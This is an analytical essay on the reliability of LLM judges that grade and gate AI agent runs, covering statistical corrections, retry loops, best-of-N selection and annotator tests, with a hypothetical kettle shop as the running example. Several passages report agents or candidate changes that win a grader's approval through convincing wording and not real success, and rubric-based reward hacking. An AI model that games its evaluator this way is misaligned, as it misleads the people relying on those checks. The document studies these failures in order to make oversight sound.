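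Two judges can be more useful when they disagree, because a person can then check those verdicts. In the example with 10% error rates, the judges would disagree on about 13% of criteria. If a person settled those correctly, only the 3.4% that both judges got wrong would remain. Requiring both judges to pass a run also reduces false passes but adds false fails. The kettle shop would have little reason to apply that rule to Claude and GPT-5.4, since both already reject many good runs. A strict judge and a permissive one would disagree more often, and the shop would have to decide whether the extra reading was worthwhile.

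## Correcting a measured success rate for the judge's errors

False passes and false fails can cancel out in an overall success rate, as they did on OS-RecoveryEval, but this isn't guaranteed. We can still use a judge too unreliable to close individual requests to measure a success rate if we know how often it makes each kind of mistake.

Trusting an average requires no guarantee about any particular run, but trusting single verdicts does. In *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked how many runs a judge could decide alone if at most 10% of those decisions could be wrong. Their small, specially trained judge could reject 30% of the runs in a set of tool-use conversations and 59% in a set of web tasks, and people would have to read the rest.

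An uncorrected average can still be far off. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested judges on 292 web-agent runs, and people had judged 32% of those runs successful. A small judge, Kev-4B, recognised 88.0% of the successes with a precision of 65.3%, so it must have passed about 43% of the runs. The published figures for the ordinary language models in the test imply that none passed more than about 27%.

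### Deriving the correction

Let p be the share of runs that truly succeed, meaning that people would call them successes. Let t be the share of successes that the judge passes, and f the false-pass rate. The judge's passes come from both successes and failures, so its overall pass rate q is

q = t × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (t − f)

Suppose the judge passes 60% of the runs under strategy A, with t = 0.90 and f = 0.20. Then p = (0.60 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.40 / 0.70, or about 57%.

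Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for judge models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and show that a judge overstates the success rate when p is below f / (f + 1 − t) and understates it when p is above. For the judge here, that threshold is 0.20 / 0.30, or 67%, so it scores weak agents too high and strong agents too low.

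Lee and colleagues also simulated a judge with t = 0.90 and f = 0.30. At most success rates, a 95% confidence interval based on the raw pass rate almost never contained the true value. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

### A difference that vanishes

Now suppose the shop tries strategy B, in which it tells the agent to finish with a detailed summary of its work. The judge passes 66% of these runs, 6 points more than under strategy A. But the summaries make failed runs more convincing, so the judge passes a larger share of them.

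| | Strategy A | Strategy B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate (q) | 60% | 66% |
| Share of successes passed (t) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| False-pass rate (f) | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Corrected success rate (p) | 57% | 56% |

B's lead disappears. If the shop had measured the error rates only under strategy A and used them for both, it would have estimated B's success rate at 66% and its lead at almost 9 points, which is less accurate than making no correction. Anyone comparing strategies therefore has to measure t and f separately for each one.

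Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case with real models. On a set of biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (t − f was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen). Correcting both scores with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points behind. With separate rates for each model, the interval included the true difference but ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead.

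Checking whether the judge's error rates differ between models doesn't fully solve the problem. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied, and Fiedler found no clear difference in how well the judge graded them. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates still produced a 9-point gap whose interval excluded zero.

The same thing can happen when only the prompt changes. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) studied how often models make unsupported claims about things that don't exist. According to an automatic scorer, a prompt that expressed certainty raised the rate by 9.3 points over a neutral prompt. When another model relabelled the same answers, the difference fell to 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. The result therefore depends on the grader, but we can't tell which grader was right because no person labelled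 the answers.

These studies used written answers rather than agent runs. *iOSWorld* provides weak evidence of the same problem with agents. Its judge agreed with people less often when it graded other agents, but the samples were small.

### When the formula breaks down

Because the formula divides by t − f, it amplifies errors more as the two rates get closer. A judge that passes 50% of successes and 45% of failures will pass between 45% and 50% of runs, however good the agent is. Each point of error in that pass rate becomes a 20-point error in the corrected rate. If t equals f, the verdicts contain no information about success.

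Too few labels can have a similar effect. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, a 2026 audit of recommendation models, estimated one of the judge's error rates for a film catalogue from just 3 labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. An impossible result shows that the error rates don't fit the data, but a wrong result between 0% and 100% gives no such sign.

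The formula also can't recover defects that the judge never detects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored transaction agents in live use and flagged no defects. The corrected defect rate is zero or less, although people had confirmed 23 defects.

The corrected success rate can also be wrong if the judge's error rates were measured on different tasks, because some failures are easier to spot than others. Suppose the shop had measured f on runs that ended at a login page, where the judge passed only 5% of failures. Using that rate for strategy B would give a corrected success rate of 72% instead of 56%.

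Researchers sometimes have to assume that a judge's error rates on labelled outputs also hold for other outputs. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, measured GPT-5.4's errors on 164 labelled pairs of review items and applied the correction to 65,704 pairs. None of the labelled pairs came from two human reviewers, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't test whether the error rates hold for such pairs. One remedy is to let the rates vary between groups of outputs, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) does. A shop could measure the rates separately for returns and exchanges, but it would need labels for each group.

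The rates also have to match the judge's current behaviour. Li (2026) points out in *Who Drifted* that such corrections treat the judge's errors as fixed, so they don't cover a judge whose behaviour changes.

### How uncertain error rates widen the interval

The shop estimates t and f from a limited number of labelled runs, so both are uncertain. Lee and colleagues give a formula that combines this uncertainty with the uncertainty in the pass rate. Without its small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate is

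[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/m0 + p² × t(1 − t)/m1] / (t − f)²

where n is the number of runs with only a judge's verdict, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of failures and successes that people labelled.

Suppose the judge grades 1,000 runs under strategy A, and people label another 100 as 60 successes and 40 failures. The three terms in the brackets are 0.00024, 0.00073 and 0.00049. Dividing their sum by 0.70² gives 0.0030, and the square root of that is the standard error, about 5.5 percentage points. The 95% interval for A's success rate is therefore 46% to 68%. The interval for the raw pass rate is narrower, at 57% to 63%, but it doesn't account for the judge's errors.

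Half of the variance comes from f, which is estimated from only 40 failures. Even if the judge graded a million runs, the interval would only narrow to 47–67%, because the extra runs wouldn't improve the estimates of t and f.

With the same numbers of runs and labels for strategy B, the interval for the difference extends from B being 19 points worse to B being 18 points better. So the data no longer support B's lead, but they don't show that the strategies are equally good. Crayton had the same difficulty with 48 labels per prompt. The correction reduced one difference from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7.

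Choosing which runs to label can help a little. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling more failures when the judge passes few runs or makes many false passes. If the shop looked for those failures only among runs the judge rejected, the sample would contain no false passes and f would appear to be zero.

These intervals assume that every run is independent, which is often untrue for agents. An agent that fails a task once will probably fail it again. Gan and colleagues found correlations of 0.25 to 0.81 between the outcomes of runs on the same task in six of their seven datasets. In one dataset, 520 runs on 13 terminal tasks carried about as much information as 30 independent runs. It is therefore better to label runs from more tasks than to label more runs of the same tasks. To calculate the interval, the shop can repeatedly resample the tasks, keeping each task's runs together, and see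 how much the result varies.

### Prediction-powered inference

The correction formula uses human labels only to estimate t and f, even though they also show directly how often the agent succeeds. Prediction-powered inference, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses both kinds of information. For a success rate, the estimate is

success rate = judge's pass rate on unlabelled runs − (judge's pass rate on labelled runs − people's pass rate on labelled runs)

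In the example, the judge passes 60% of the 1,000 unlabelled runs. On the 100 labelled runs, it passes 62% and people pass 60%, so its pass rate is 2 points too high. The corrected estimate is 60% − 2 points = 58%.

A tuned version, PPI++, gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they correlate weakly with people's verdicts. The table compares the methods on the same data.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
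|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate, uncorrected | 60% | 57% to 63% |
| 100 human labels alone | 60% | 50% to 70% |
| Correction formula | 57% | 46% to 68% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 58% | 50% to 66% |
| PPI++ | 59% | 52% to 66% |

The correction formula does slightly worse than using the human labels alone. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large samples, prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than the correction formula.

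The advantage depends on the labelled runs being a random sample of the runs the shop wants to measure. Suppose the shop keeps its old labels after an update that cuts the agent's true success rate to 30%. With t and f unchanged, the judge passes 41% of the new runs. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the old 2 points and gives 39%, while the correction formula gives the correct (0.41 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 30%. Lee and colleagues prefer the formula for this reason. But it helps only if t and f are unchanged, and an update that changes the success rate may well change the kinds of failure too, which could change f.

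To compare two strategies, it is usually better to label a random sample of runs from each and use PPI++. This can't make up for a very poor judge, though. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and the interval excluded the true difference.

### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked how much any unbiased method could gain from a judge, even with unlimited free verdicts. The answer depends on the correlation r between the judge's verdicts and people's. At best, each human label is worth

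1 / (1 − r²)

labels used alone. In the 100-run example, r is 0.71, so the limit is about 2. With 1,000 judge verdicts, PPI++ gets close to this limit, making 100 labels worth about 183.

Their main result is that a judge can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half if it agrees with people no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task. For example, if an agent succeeds on 90% of its runs and a judge grades 90% of them correctly, the judge's mistakes are as common as the agent's failures. People then have to label a lot of runs to measure those mistakes, and could have used the same labels to count the failures directly.

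High agreement with people doesn't remove this limit or rule out a large bias. A judge that agrees with people on 95% of runs may overstate one agent's success rate by 5 points and understate another's by 5. Without more information about the judge's errors, we can trust its ranking of two agents only if their true success rates differ by more than 10 points.

In experiments on knowledge questions and chat answers, Dorner and colleagues found that the possible gain was usually below a factor of two. The main exception was when strong models judged a much weaker one. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges would have made their correction formula more precise than human labels alone on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chat answers. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was already good enough to do so.

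A judge can save more human labels when judging is easier than doing the task. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge errs half as often as the agent fails, each human label used with the judge can be worth up to four labels used without it, instead of two. This may sometimes apply to grading agents, since checking a refund record is easier than handling the whole return. If an agent succeeds half the time and the judge correctly grades 95% of successes and 95% of failures, each human label could be worth about five.

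## What happens when a judge's verdict decides the agent's next step

The corrections for a judge's errors apply to averages, after the runs are over. Many systems use the verdict earlier, while it can still change what the agent does. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, supports both uses. Its LangSmith evaluations score finished outputs in batches. Its RubricMiddleware has a grader read the transcript when the agent stops, and sends the agent back to work until every criterion passes or the attempt limit is reached.

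When a judge is used only to report results, human labels can correct the error that its wrong verdicts introduce into the average score. But if a verdict also decides the agent's next step, a mistake can lead the agent to close a customer's request without a refund, and correcting the average won't help that customer.

### Five ways to act on a verdict

A strategy is judge-gated if a judge's verdict decides what happens next. The main kinds differ in what the verdict controls and what harm a wrong verdict can do.

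| Strategy | What the verdict decides | A mistake in the kettle shop |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | Whether the result stands | The shop closes a request without refunding the customer |
| Retry until passed | Whether the agent tries again | The agent repeats a refund that had already gone through |
| Choose the best of several runs | Which result to use | The shop picks the run that issued store credit |
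| Hand doubtful cases to a person | Whether anyone looks | A confident false pass never reaches a person |
| Keep or discard a change to the agent | Whether a new prompt or tool becomes permanent | A worse prompt handles every later return |

These approaches can be combined. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a judge that is unsure about a factual answer searches the web and grades the answer again, and it refers the case to a person only if it is still unsure.

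Retrying after a grader's verdict is already an ordinary product feature. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced a service in which a developer writes a rubric and a separate grader checks the agent's work against it, without seeing the agent's reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the agent receives the grader's comments for its next attempt and gets three attempts by default, with a maximum of 20.

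Claude Code, the company's coding agent, has a similar command called /goal. After each turn, a small model reads the conversation and decides whether the agent should continue. This model doesn't run commands or open files, so Anthropic advises users to set conditions that the agent's output can demonstrate, such as a test result.

### What retrying does to wrong deliveries

Suppose the shop's agent succeeds on 40% of its attempts, and the judge passes 90% of successes (t = 0.90) and 20% of failures (f = 0.20). Suppose also that attempts are independent and each starts from a clean order. The judge then passes 0.40 × 0.90 = 36% of attempts correctly and 0.60 × 0.20 = 12% wrongly. In total it passes 48% of attempts, and 75% of those are successes.

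If the agent keeps trying until the judge passes an attempt, the result is still right 75% of the time, whichever attempt it comes from. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives the general rule. The share of accepted work that is wrong equals the chance that an attempt is wrong and passes, divided by the chance that an attempt passes (0.12 / 0.48 = 25%), and the average number of attempts is 1 divided by the chance that an attempt passes (about 2.1).

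Retrying therefore increases the number of results delivered, while the share that are correct stays the same. With up to five attempts, the shop delivers a result on 1 − 0.52^5 = 96% of tasks, and a quarter of those results are wrong. The table compares this with having no gate, and includes a set of hard tasks on which the agent succeeds only 5% of the time.

| | Right result | Wrong result | No result |
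|---|---|---|---|
| **Success chance 0.40** | | | |
| No gate, one attempt | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Gate, one attempt | 36% | 12% | 52% |
| Gate, up to five attempts | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| **Success chance 0.05** | | | |
| No gate, one attempt | 5% | 95% | 0% |
| Gate, one attempt | 4.5% | 19% | 76.5% |
| Gate, up to five attempts | 14% | 60% | 26% |

Whether the five-attempt gate is an improvement depends on what it replaces. A shop that now sends out every result unchecked would deliver more correct results and fewer wrong ones. A shop that now allows one attempt and passes rejected requests to staff would save a lot of staff time, but its wrong deliveries would double from 12% to 24%.

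On the hard tasks, only 19% of the attempts the judge passes are correct, because precision falls when most attempts fail, so retrying mostly adds wrong results. At 20 attempts, the maximum in Anthropic's service, independent retries would deliver a result on nearly every hard task, and about four in five of those results would be wrong. A limit on retries therefore matters most on tasks the agent can rarely do. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* advises users to set explicit limits, such as five tries, and to reserve such loops for tasks with verifiable end points.

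False fails also do more damage in a loop than in a report. With these error rates and five attempts, the judge rejects a successful refund at least once on about 7 tasks in 100 and sends the agent back to work. The agent may then issue a second refund if it doesn't notice the first. The shop's payment system should refuse a second refund on the same item, whatever the judge's verdict.

Errors accumulate when a judge must approve each step of a longer job. If 2% of the steps it accepts are wrong, and these errors are independent, about 18% of ten-step jobs will contain at least one wrong step.

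### When attempts at the same task are alike

Attempts at the same task usually aren't independent, because the agent may keep failing and the judge may keep making the same mistake. Gan and colleagues warn that guarantees that assume independence are too optimistic for such runs. The table shows the extreme cases for an agent with an average success rate of 40% and a limit of five attempts. Figures are rounded.

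| What stays the same across attempts at a task | Right result | Wrong result | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Whether the agent succeeds | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Whether the judge errs on a success or a failure | 74% | 13% | 14% |
| Both | 36% | 12% | 52% |

In the second row, the agent always succeeds on 40% of tasks and always fails on the rest. Retrying a task it always fails only gives the judge more chances to pass a failure. Over five attempts, the chance that the judge passes at least one is 1 − 0.80^5 = 67%, so half of the delivered results are wrong.

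Repeated errors by the judge have the opposite effect. A judge that detects the first failure on a task will also detect the next four, so wrong deliveries stay close to the 12% of a single attempt. This consistency makes retrying safer, although it made majority voting less useful. If the agent and the judge both produce the same output on every attempt, five attempts give the same result as one.

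Real loops fall somewhere between these rows, and feedback complicates them. An agent that learns that its refund failed can fix the refund, or it can write a more convincing report. Anthropic reports that its grading loop raised the success rate by as much as 10 points over an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. Independent retries would help less on very hard tasks than on moderately hard ones, so the feedback may well have contributed. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the results its grader accepted were wrong, and the shop would need to know that before closing requests automatically.

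### Choosing the best of several runs

A judge that agrees well with people overall may be unable to distinguish between runs of the same task, which it must do to choose among them. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives the example of four answers with true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same top score, the choice is random and the expected quality is 0.74. The same judge may look accurate across a dataset because its scores separate easy prompts from hard ones.

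*Time to REFLECT* (2026) tests this ability on research agents, which search for sources and write reports. The researchers had a model add one fault to each recorded run, such as an invented finding or a search that dropped one of the user's conditions. Two annotators checked that the fault was present in the edited version and absent from the original. For each of the resulting 472 pairs, a judge scored the two versions separately and was counted as correct if it gave the original the higher score.

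None of the 14 judges did well. The best results were 45.7% on reasoning faults, 54.5% on faults in using tools and 47.5% on faults in the final report. The judges then had to pick each original out from among four to seven flawed versions, as they would when choosing the best of several runs. Accuracy fell further, especially for recordings of the agent's process, which are longer and harder to compare than final reports.

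Ties count as mistakes in this test, so a judge that scores below 50% isn't necessarily worse than a coin toss. Qwen3-32B scored 0% on reasoning faults, probably because it gave nearly every pair equal scores. Some of the planted faults are also tiny, such as "admit" for "admits", and a user would lose little if the judge chose that version. Some drop in accuracy is unavoidable with more candidates, since the original has to outscore all of them. REFLECT shows that judges' scores are too coarse to separate nearly identical runs, but it is weaker evidence about runs that differ a lot.

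Judges did better when they saw only the relevant step and what came before it. On reasoning faults, GPT-5.4's score rose from 37.1% to 55.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24.1% to 55.4%. A company wouldn't know in advance which step to show, so it would have to grade every step.

Selection can work when the candidates vary more. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a model answered each question between 4 and 40 times, a judge picked one answer, and a separate model graded it. The picked answers scored higher than a single answer, by an average of 7.8 points with 4 candidates and 17.2 points with 40. The study tested written answers rather than agent runs. One of its two judges also came from the same model family as the grader, so a shared preference may account for part of the gain.

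Comparing runs directly may also avoid some ties. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) turns each run into a short description of what changed on the screen and has a judge compare the descriptions. Its best result came from ten runs per task, five by GPT-5 and five by Claude Opus 4.5. Ten runs are practical on a test computer, but in a live shop they could issue ten refunds. The agent would have to work on copies of the order and carry out only the chosen run.

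### Limiting what the judge can overrule

A judge's mistakes matter less when it has less power over the outcome. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) tested this on short answers. For each question, it compared four ways of choosing from a fixed set of candidate answers: taking the first, taking the most common, taking the one a small judge (DeepSeek-R1 7B) preferred, and letting the judge overrule the most common answer only in certain cases.

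For questions with supporting documents, the system kept the most common answer by default. It switched to the judge's choice only if that answer appeared word for word in the documents and the most common one didn't. If neither appeared, the system could use a newly derived answer that did.

| How the system chose | 500 maths problems | 300 document questions | 30 new document questions |
|---|---|---|---|
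| First answer | 55.4% | 15.3% | 4 right |
| Most common answer | 55.8% | 15.3% | 6 right |
| Judge's favourite | 56.8% | 15.7% | 3 right |
| Limited judge | 58.2% | 17.3% | 8 right |

The last column is the most striking because the researchers fixed the rule before they tried those 30 questions. With full authority, the judge did worse than taking the first answer, but the best method used the same judge under the rule. That method kept the most common answer on 22 questions, used the judge's choice on 4 and a new answer on 4. It never replaced a correct most common answer with a wrong one.

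The improvement seems to come at least partly from new answers, although Zhang and colleagues attribute it entirely to what the judge could overrule. On the maths problems, their rule never uses the judge's favourite answer. It returns a newly derived and checked answer if there is one and the most common answer otherwise, so the gain there comes from an extra attempt at the problem. On the documents, too, the new answers gave the system options that the other methods didn't have. The samples are also small, and even 8 right against 3 could be chance (p = 0.06). The study supports the narrower point that a poor judge does little harm when it needs evidence to change the default.

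The kettle shop could apply this by closing a request only when the judge cites a refund reference and code finds it in the payment records. The code would also have to check the item and the amount, since the reference might be for the toaster refund.

### Keeping or discarding a change to the agent

Some systems let a model propose changes to an agent's instructions and keep those that score better. *Local-First RSI* (Wang and Kong, 2026) compared two gates for deciding which changes to keep. The instructions told a small model how to shorten a text without losing certain items. One gate was ordinary code that checked whether the items were still there and applied a statistical test to the scores. The other was a 32-billion-parameter model, running on a laptop, that scored the shortened texts from 0 to 10.

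Both gates, the judge and the code, received one real improvement and several planted changes, which used wording meant to please a grader and did little or nothing to improve the result. Over three trials, the code kept only the real improvement each time, while the judge rejected it each time and kept 8 of the 11 planted changes. In the first trial, the real improvement raised the true score by 1.07 on a 2-point scale but slightly lowered the judge's score. A planted change that raised the true score by 0.13 raised the judge's score by 3 points.

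The contrast is less general than it looks. The 11 cases came from only five kinds of planted change, and all three trials used the same kind of real improvement. The code also defined the "true" score, which gave it an advantage it would lose if it looked for the wrong items. The judge was a compressed local model, much weaker than the best available. The experiment does show that a judge can reward wording so strongly that it ranks a useless change above a good one.

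The same thing can happen gradually, without anyone planting bad candidates. Selection or training based on a judge's verdicts favours work that the judge rates highly. This does little harm when the judge's errors are random, and more accurate judges did produce better phone agents in the MobileJudgeBench experiments. But when the judge consistently overrates something, such as a confident summary, repeated selection will produce more of it.

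### How far stronger judges help

A stronger judge would often make fewer of these mistakes. In the retry example, cutting the false-pass rate from 20% to 5% would reduce the share of deliveries that are wrong from 25% to 8%. But a stronger judge still can't make up for missing information.

*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) tested this on a small scale. An agent edited a website to get more sign-ups, and a program simulated how visitors would respond. After each edit, a gate determined whether to keep it. One gate relied on the agent's own claim, one on a judge stronger than the agent, and one on the simulated number of sign-ups. Each gate controlled three runs of six edits.

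The agent claimed an improvement every time, so the first gate kept all 18 edits, of which 10 made things worse. The judge read the whole site and the changes, and had instructions to reject by default. It kept 9 edits, of which 4 made things worse, and it rejected 3 of the 8 real improvements. The sites started with about 33 sign-ups and finished with an average of 77 when the agent's own claims decided which edits to keep, 87 when the judge decided and 113 when the simulated count decided.

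In a second task, success meant meeting five requirements that anyone could check by reading the site, such as having an email field. The judge kept no unproductive edits in that task. Its errors in the first task came from having to predict how visitors would react. The test was tiny and the visitors' preferences were invented, so the error rates won't carry over to other jobs. But the difference between checking and predicting also applies to the kettle shop. A strong judge can check whether a refund exists if it sees the record, but it can't tell from the record whether a new returns message will bring customers back.

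The rubric can also limit a strong judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a model before and after training on rubric scores. Strong judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric, but preferred the original when they judged overall quality without it. Stronger checking reduced this disagreement but didn't remove it, because the rubric left out qualities such as concision.

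### Putting hard checks first

Another approach is to let code make the decisions it can and leave the rest to the judge. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) supports this with a simple proof. If an attempt must pass both the code check and the judge, adding the judge can add false fails on that attempt but not false passes. If passing either one is enough, the reverse is true.

The guarantee holds for one attempt but can fail when the agent retries. Suppose the shop's code passes every success and 10% of failures, and the agent again succeeds 40% of the time. With five attempts and no judge, 12% of tasks end in a wrong delivery. Adding the usual kettle judge cuts this to 3% if its errors are independent of the code's. But suppose the failures that pass the code are convincing enough that the judge passes them all, while it rejects half of the successes. Each rejected success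 then gives the agent another chance to fail convincingly, and wrong deliveries rise to 18%. Adding a second gate to a retry loop helps only if, among the attempts the first gate passes, the second passes a larger share of successes than of failures.

Checks written in code can also be wrong. Bhardwaj and colleagues examined a catalogue of 69 agent loops and found 47 faulty checks that had already passed review. Some approved a job if the agent had deleted the file the check was meant to inspect. After repairs, the checks accepted none of 209 deliberately damaged results, but they accepted 23.3% of results damaged in new ways. Checks can also reject correct work. In *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests checks written by models, GPT-6 Astra's check for one banking task rejected all nine valid solutions because it didn't allow a harmless query. In a retry loop, that check would have sent the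 agent back until its attempts ran out.

### What fresh labels can fix

Even with perfect grading, a system's score can overstate its progress. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied loops that rewrote a model's instructions and kept each version that scored better on a fixed set of questions with known answers. The final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on new questions when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

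The cause is selection. Suppose a change really lowers the success rate by 4 points, and the test has a standard error of 4 points. The change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time, with an average apparent gain of about 2 points in those cases. A loop that tries many changes will find some that look better only by chance. In Hu and Tang's detailed runs, only 4% to 39% of the changes proposed after the first rewrite were real improvements.

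Scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. This makes the measured improvement more accurate on average, but it doesn't necessarily lead to more improvement. The stricter acceptance rules that Hu and Tang tried didn't reliably produce better final versions.

Updating the judge during the search may help more than checking only the final choice. *JET* (2026), a system that improves agent programs, compared a judge that changed during the search with one whose rubric stayed fixed. The programs developed under the changing judge scored 0.78 on average, against 0.70 under the fixed one. Choosing perfectly among the programs produced under the fixed judge would have closed only about a tenth of that gap, so most of the difference came from which programs the search produced.

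For the kettle shop, this means labelling runs made with the gate on. *AgentTrustCI* (2026) sensibly proposes that a judge start as an adviser beside fixed checks, while people measure how often they agree with it. But runs from that stage can't show what the agent does once the judge's comments guide its next attempt. The shop should label a random sample of accepted results from runs with the gate on and record which attempt each came from. If 25 of 100 sampled results are wrong, the true error rate among accepted results is probably between 17% and 34%. If more of the errors come from later attempts, the shop can lower the retry limit and keep the gate.

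## The evidence needed before a judge-gated strategy becomes the default

People who turn on an optional feature usually know what they want it for and check what it does. A default also affects people who never chose it and covers tasks that nobody tested. If a few of the shop's staff let a judge close simple returns, they will probably notice when it closes one wrongly. Once the shop makes this the default, the judge will also handle exchanges, gift orders and messages in Polish, and staff who don't know about the judge won't look for its mistakes. Good results from the first group are weak evidence about these cases, because those staff picked requests that suited the judge.

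The number of people affected also grows. If the shop wrongly closes 2% of requests, it fails 4 customers in a trial of 200 requests and 400 customers in 20,000.

The case for a new default rests on seven premises. A strategy that fails one of them can still be offered as an option.

| Premise | Objection | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The judge matches people's verdicts on these tasks | It may match only because most runs are easy | Labels from several people, with false passes counted separately |
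| 2. It also matches on the new strategy's own runs | The strategy may change how runs fail | Fresh labels on those runs |
| 3. The strategy improves a result that the gating judge doesn't measure | The agent may only be getting better at pleasing the judge | Payment records, or readers who can't see the judge's verdict |
| 4. The gain exceeds noise | Agents succeed partly by luck | Both strategies run on the same tasks |
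| 5. No important group of tasks gets worse | An average can hide a loss | A limit on the loss in each group, set beforehand |
| 6. The gain justifies the cost and delay | Grading and retries take time and money | Cost per correct result, including staff time |
| 7. The shop can reverse the decision | Some errors can't be undone | A tested switch and a way to find affected customers |

### Whether the judge can stand in for a person

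The best-known test of the first premise is in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025). It measures whether using the judge is at least as good as recruiting one more human annotator. The judge and at least three people label the same 50 to 100 items.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cem label 100 of the shop's runs. The test first leaves Ann out and checks, run by run, whether she or the judge agrees better with Ben and Cem. Let ρ(judge) be the share of runs on which the judge does at least as well as Ann, and ρ(Ann) the share on which she does at least as well as the judge. The judge beats Ann if the data show that

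ρ(judge) > ρ(Ann) − ε

where ε is an allowance for the cost of human work. The test repeats this for Ben and Cem, with a correction for making three comparisons. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people.

If Ann does better on 10 runs, the judge does better on 6, and they tie on 84, then ρ(judge) is 0.90 and ρ(Ann) is 0.94, a gap of 0.04 with a standard error of 0.04. The judge clearly beats Ann with ε = 0.2 but not with ε = 0.1.

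Both thresholds are conventions. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers, with stricter pass marks where the stakes are high. The choice of ε can decide the result. In their data, almost every model passed almost every test when ε was above 0.3, and almost none passed when it was below 0.05. An ε of 0.2 is generous because, given enough labels, a judge could pass even if the runs where it did worse than each expert outnumbered the runs where it did better by 15 in every hundred.

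The basic test also treats false passes and false fails alike. Suppose 95 of the 100 runs succeeded, and Ann, Ben and Cem agree about all of them. A judge that passes every run loses to each person on only 5 runs, so it passes the test at all three suggested values of ε. Calderon and colleagues found a similar problem in a set of article summaries. People gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time, and a small model that also gave high scores did much better on the test than stronger models. Calderon and colleagues offer a reweighting for such lopsided labels, which a team with a good agent would need because most of its runs succeed.

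A newer version, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), avoids this problem. It replaces one of three human labels on each item with the judge's and measures how much the panel's agreement changes, after correcting for chance. The judge passes if the data show that disagreement grows by less than 10%, a convention chosen using simulations. The judge that passes everything would fail this test, because Ann, Ben and Cem never disagree, so any disagreement it adds exceeds the limit. The test also works when different people label different items.

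Across 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, models passed the test in 71 of 201 cases with a standard prompt. Picking the best prompt for each case raised this to 95, but choosing and testing a prompt on the same labels favours the judge. On one dataset with known correct answers, 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. About 100 items were often enough for the test. But no test based on human labels can detect a mistake that the judge and the people share.

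*PersonalAI 2.0* (2026), which describes an agent that retrieves stored knowledge, uses a weaker argument. It treats its judge as validated because 14 of 15 comparisons with people showed no significant difference. But a small sample can miss a real difference, and the test it used, McNemar's, checks only whether one kind of error is more common than the other. A judge that made many false passes and equally many false fails would show no significant difference.

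*Suitability Filter* (2025) explains that a non-inferiority test starts by assuming that the new method is worse by more than a margin set in advance. The judge passes only if the data rule this out, so it fails when there are too few labels. Both annotator tests work this way.

### Validating the judge, then freezing it

*Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026) gives a clear example of how to validate a judge before using it widely. It studies agent skills, which are written instructions an agent can load for a type of work, such as editing spreadsheets. For each instruction and each run, the judge decided whether the instruction applied and, if so, whether the agent followed it.

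Two people first labelled 359 pairs of instructions and runs and agreed on 95.5% of them (a kappa of 0.92), which showed that the labelling rules were clear. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then labelled the same pairs and agreed with the people on 81.9% (a kappa of 0.70). After this check, the researchers froze the prompt, the format of the evidence and the method for converting answers into labels, which kept them from adjusting the judge until it gave the results they hoped for. They then used the frozen judge on all the other runs.

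The sample of 359 matches the size a standard formula gives for estimating a percentage to within 5 points in a population of 5,298. That is enough to measure overall agreement but too few to measure a rare error well. The judge also fell well short of human agreement, so these results support using it for averages more than for decisions about single runs.

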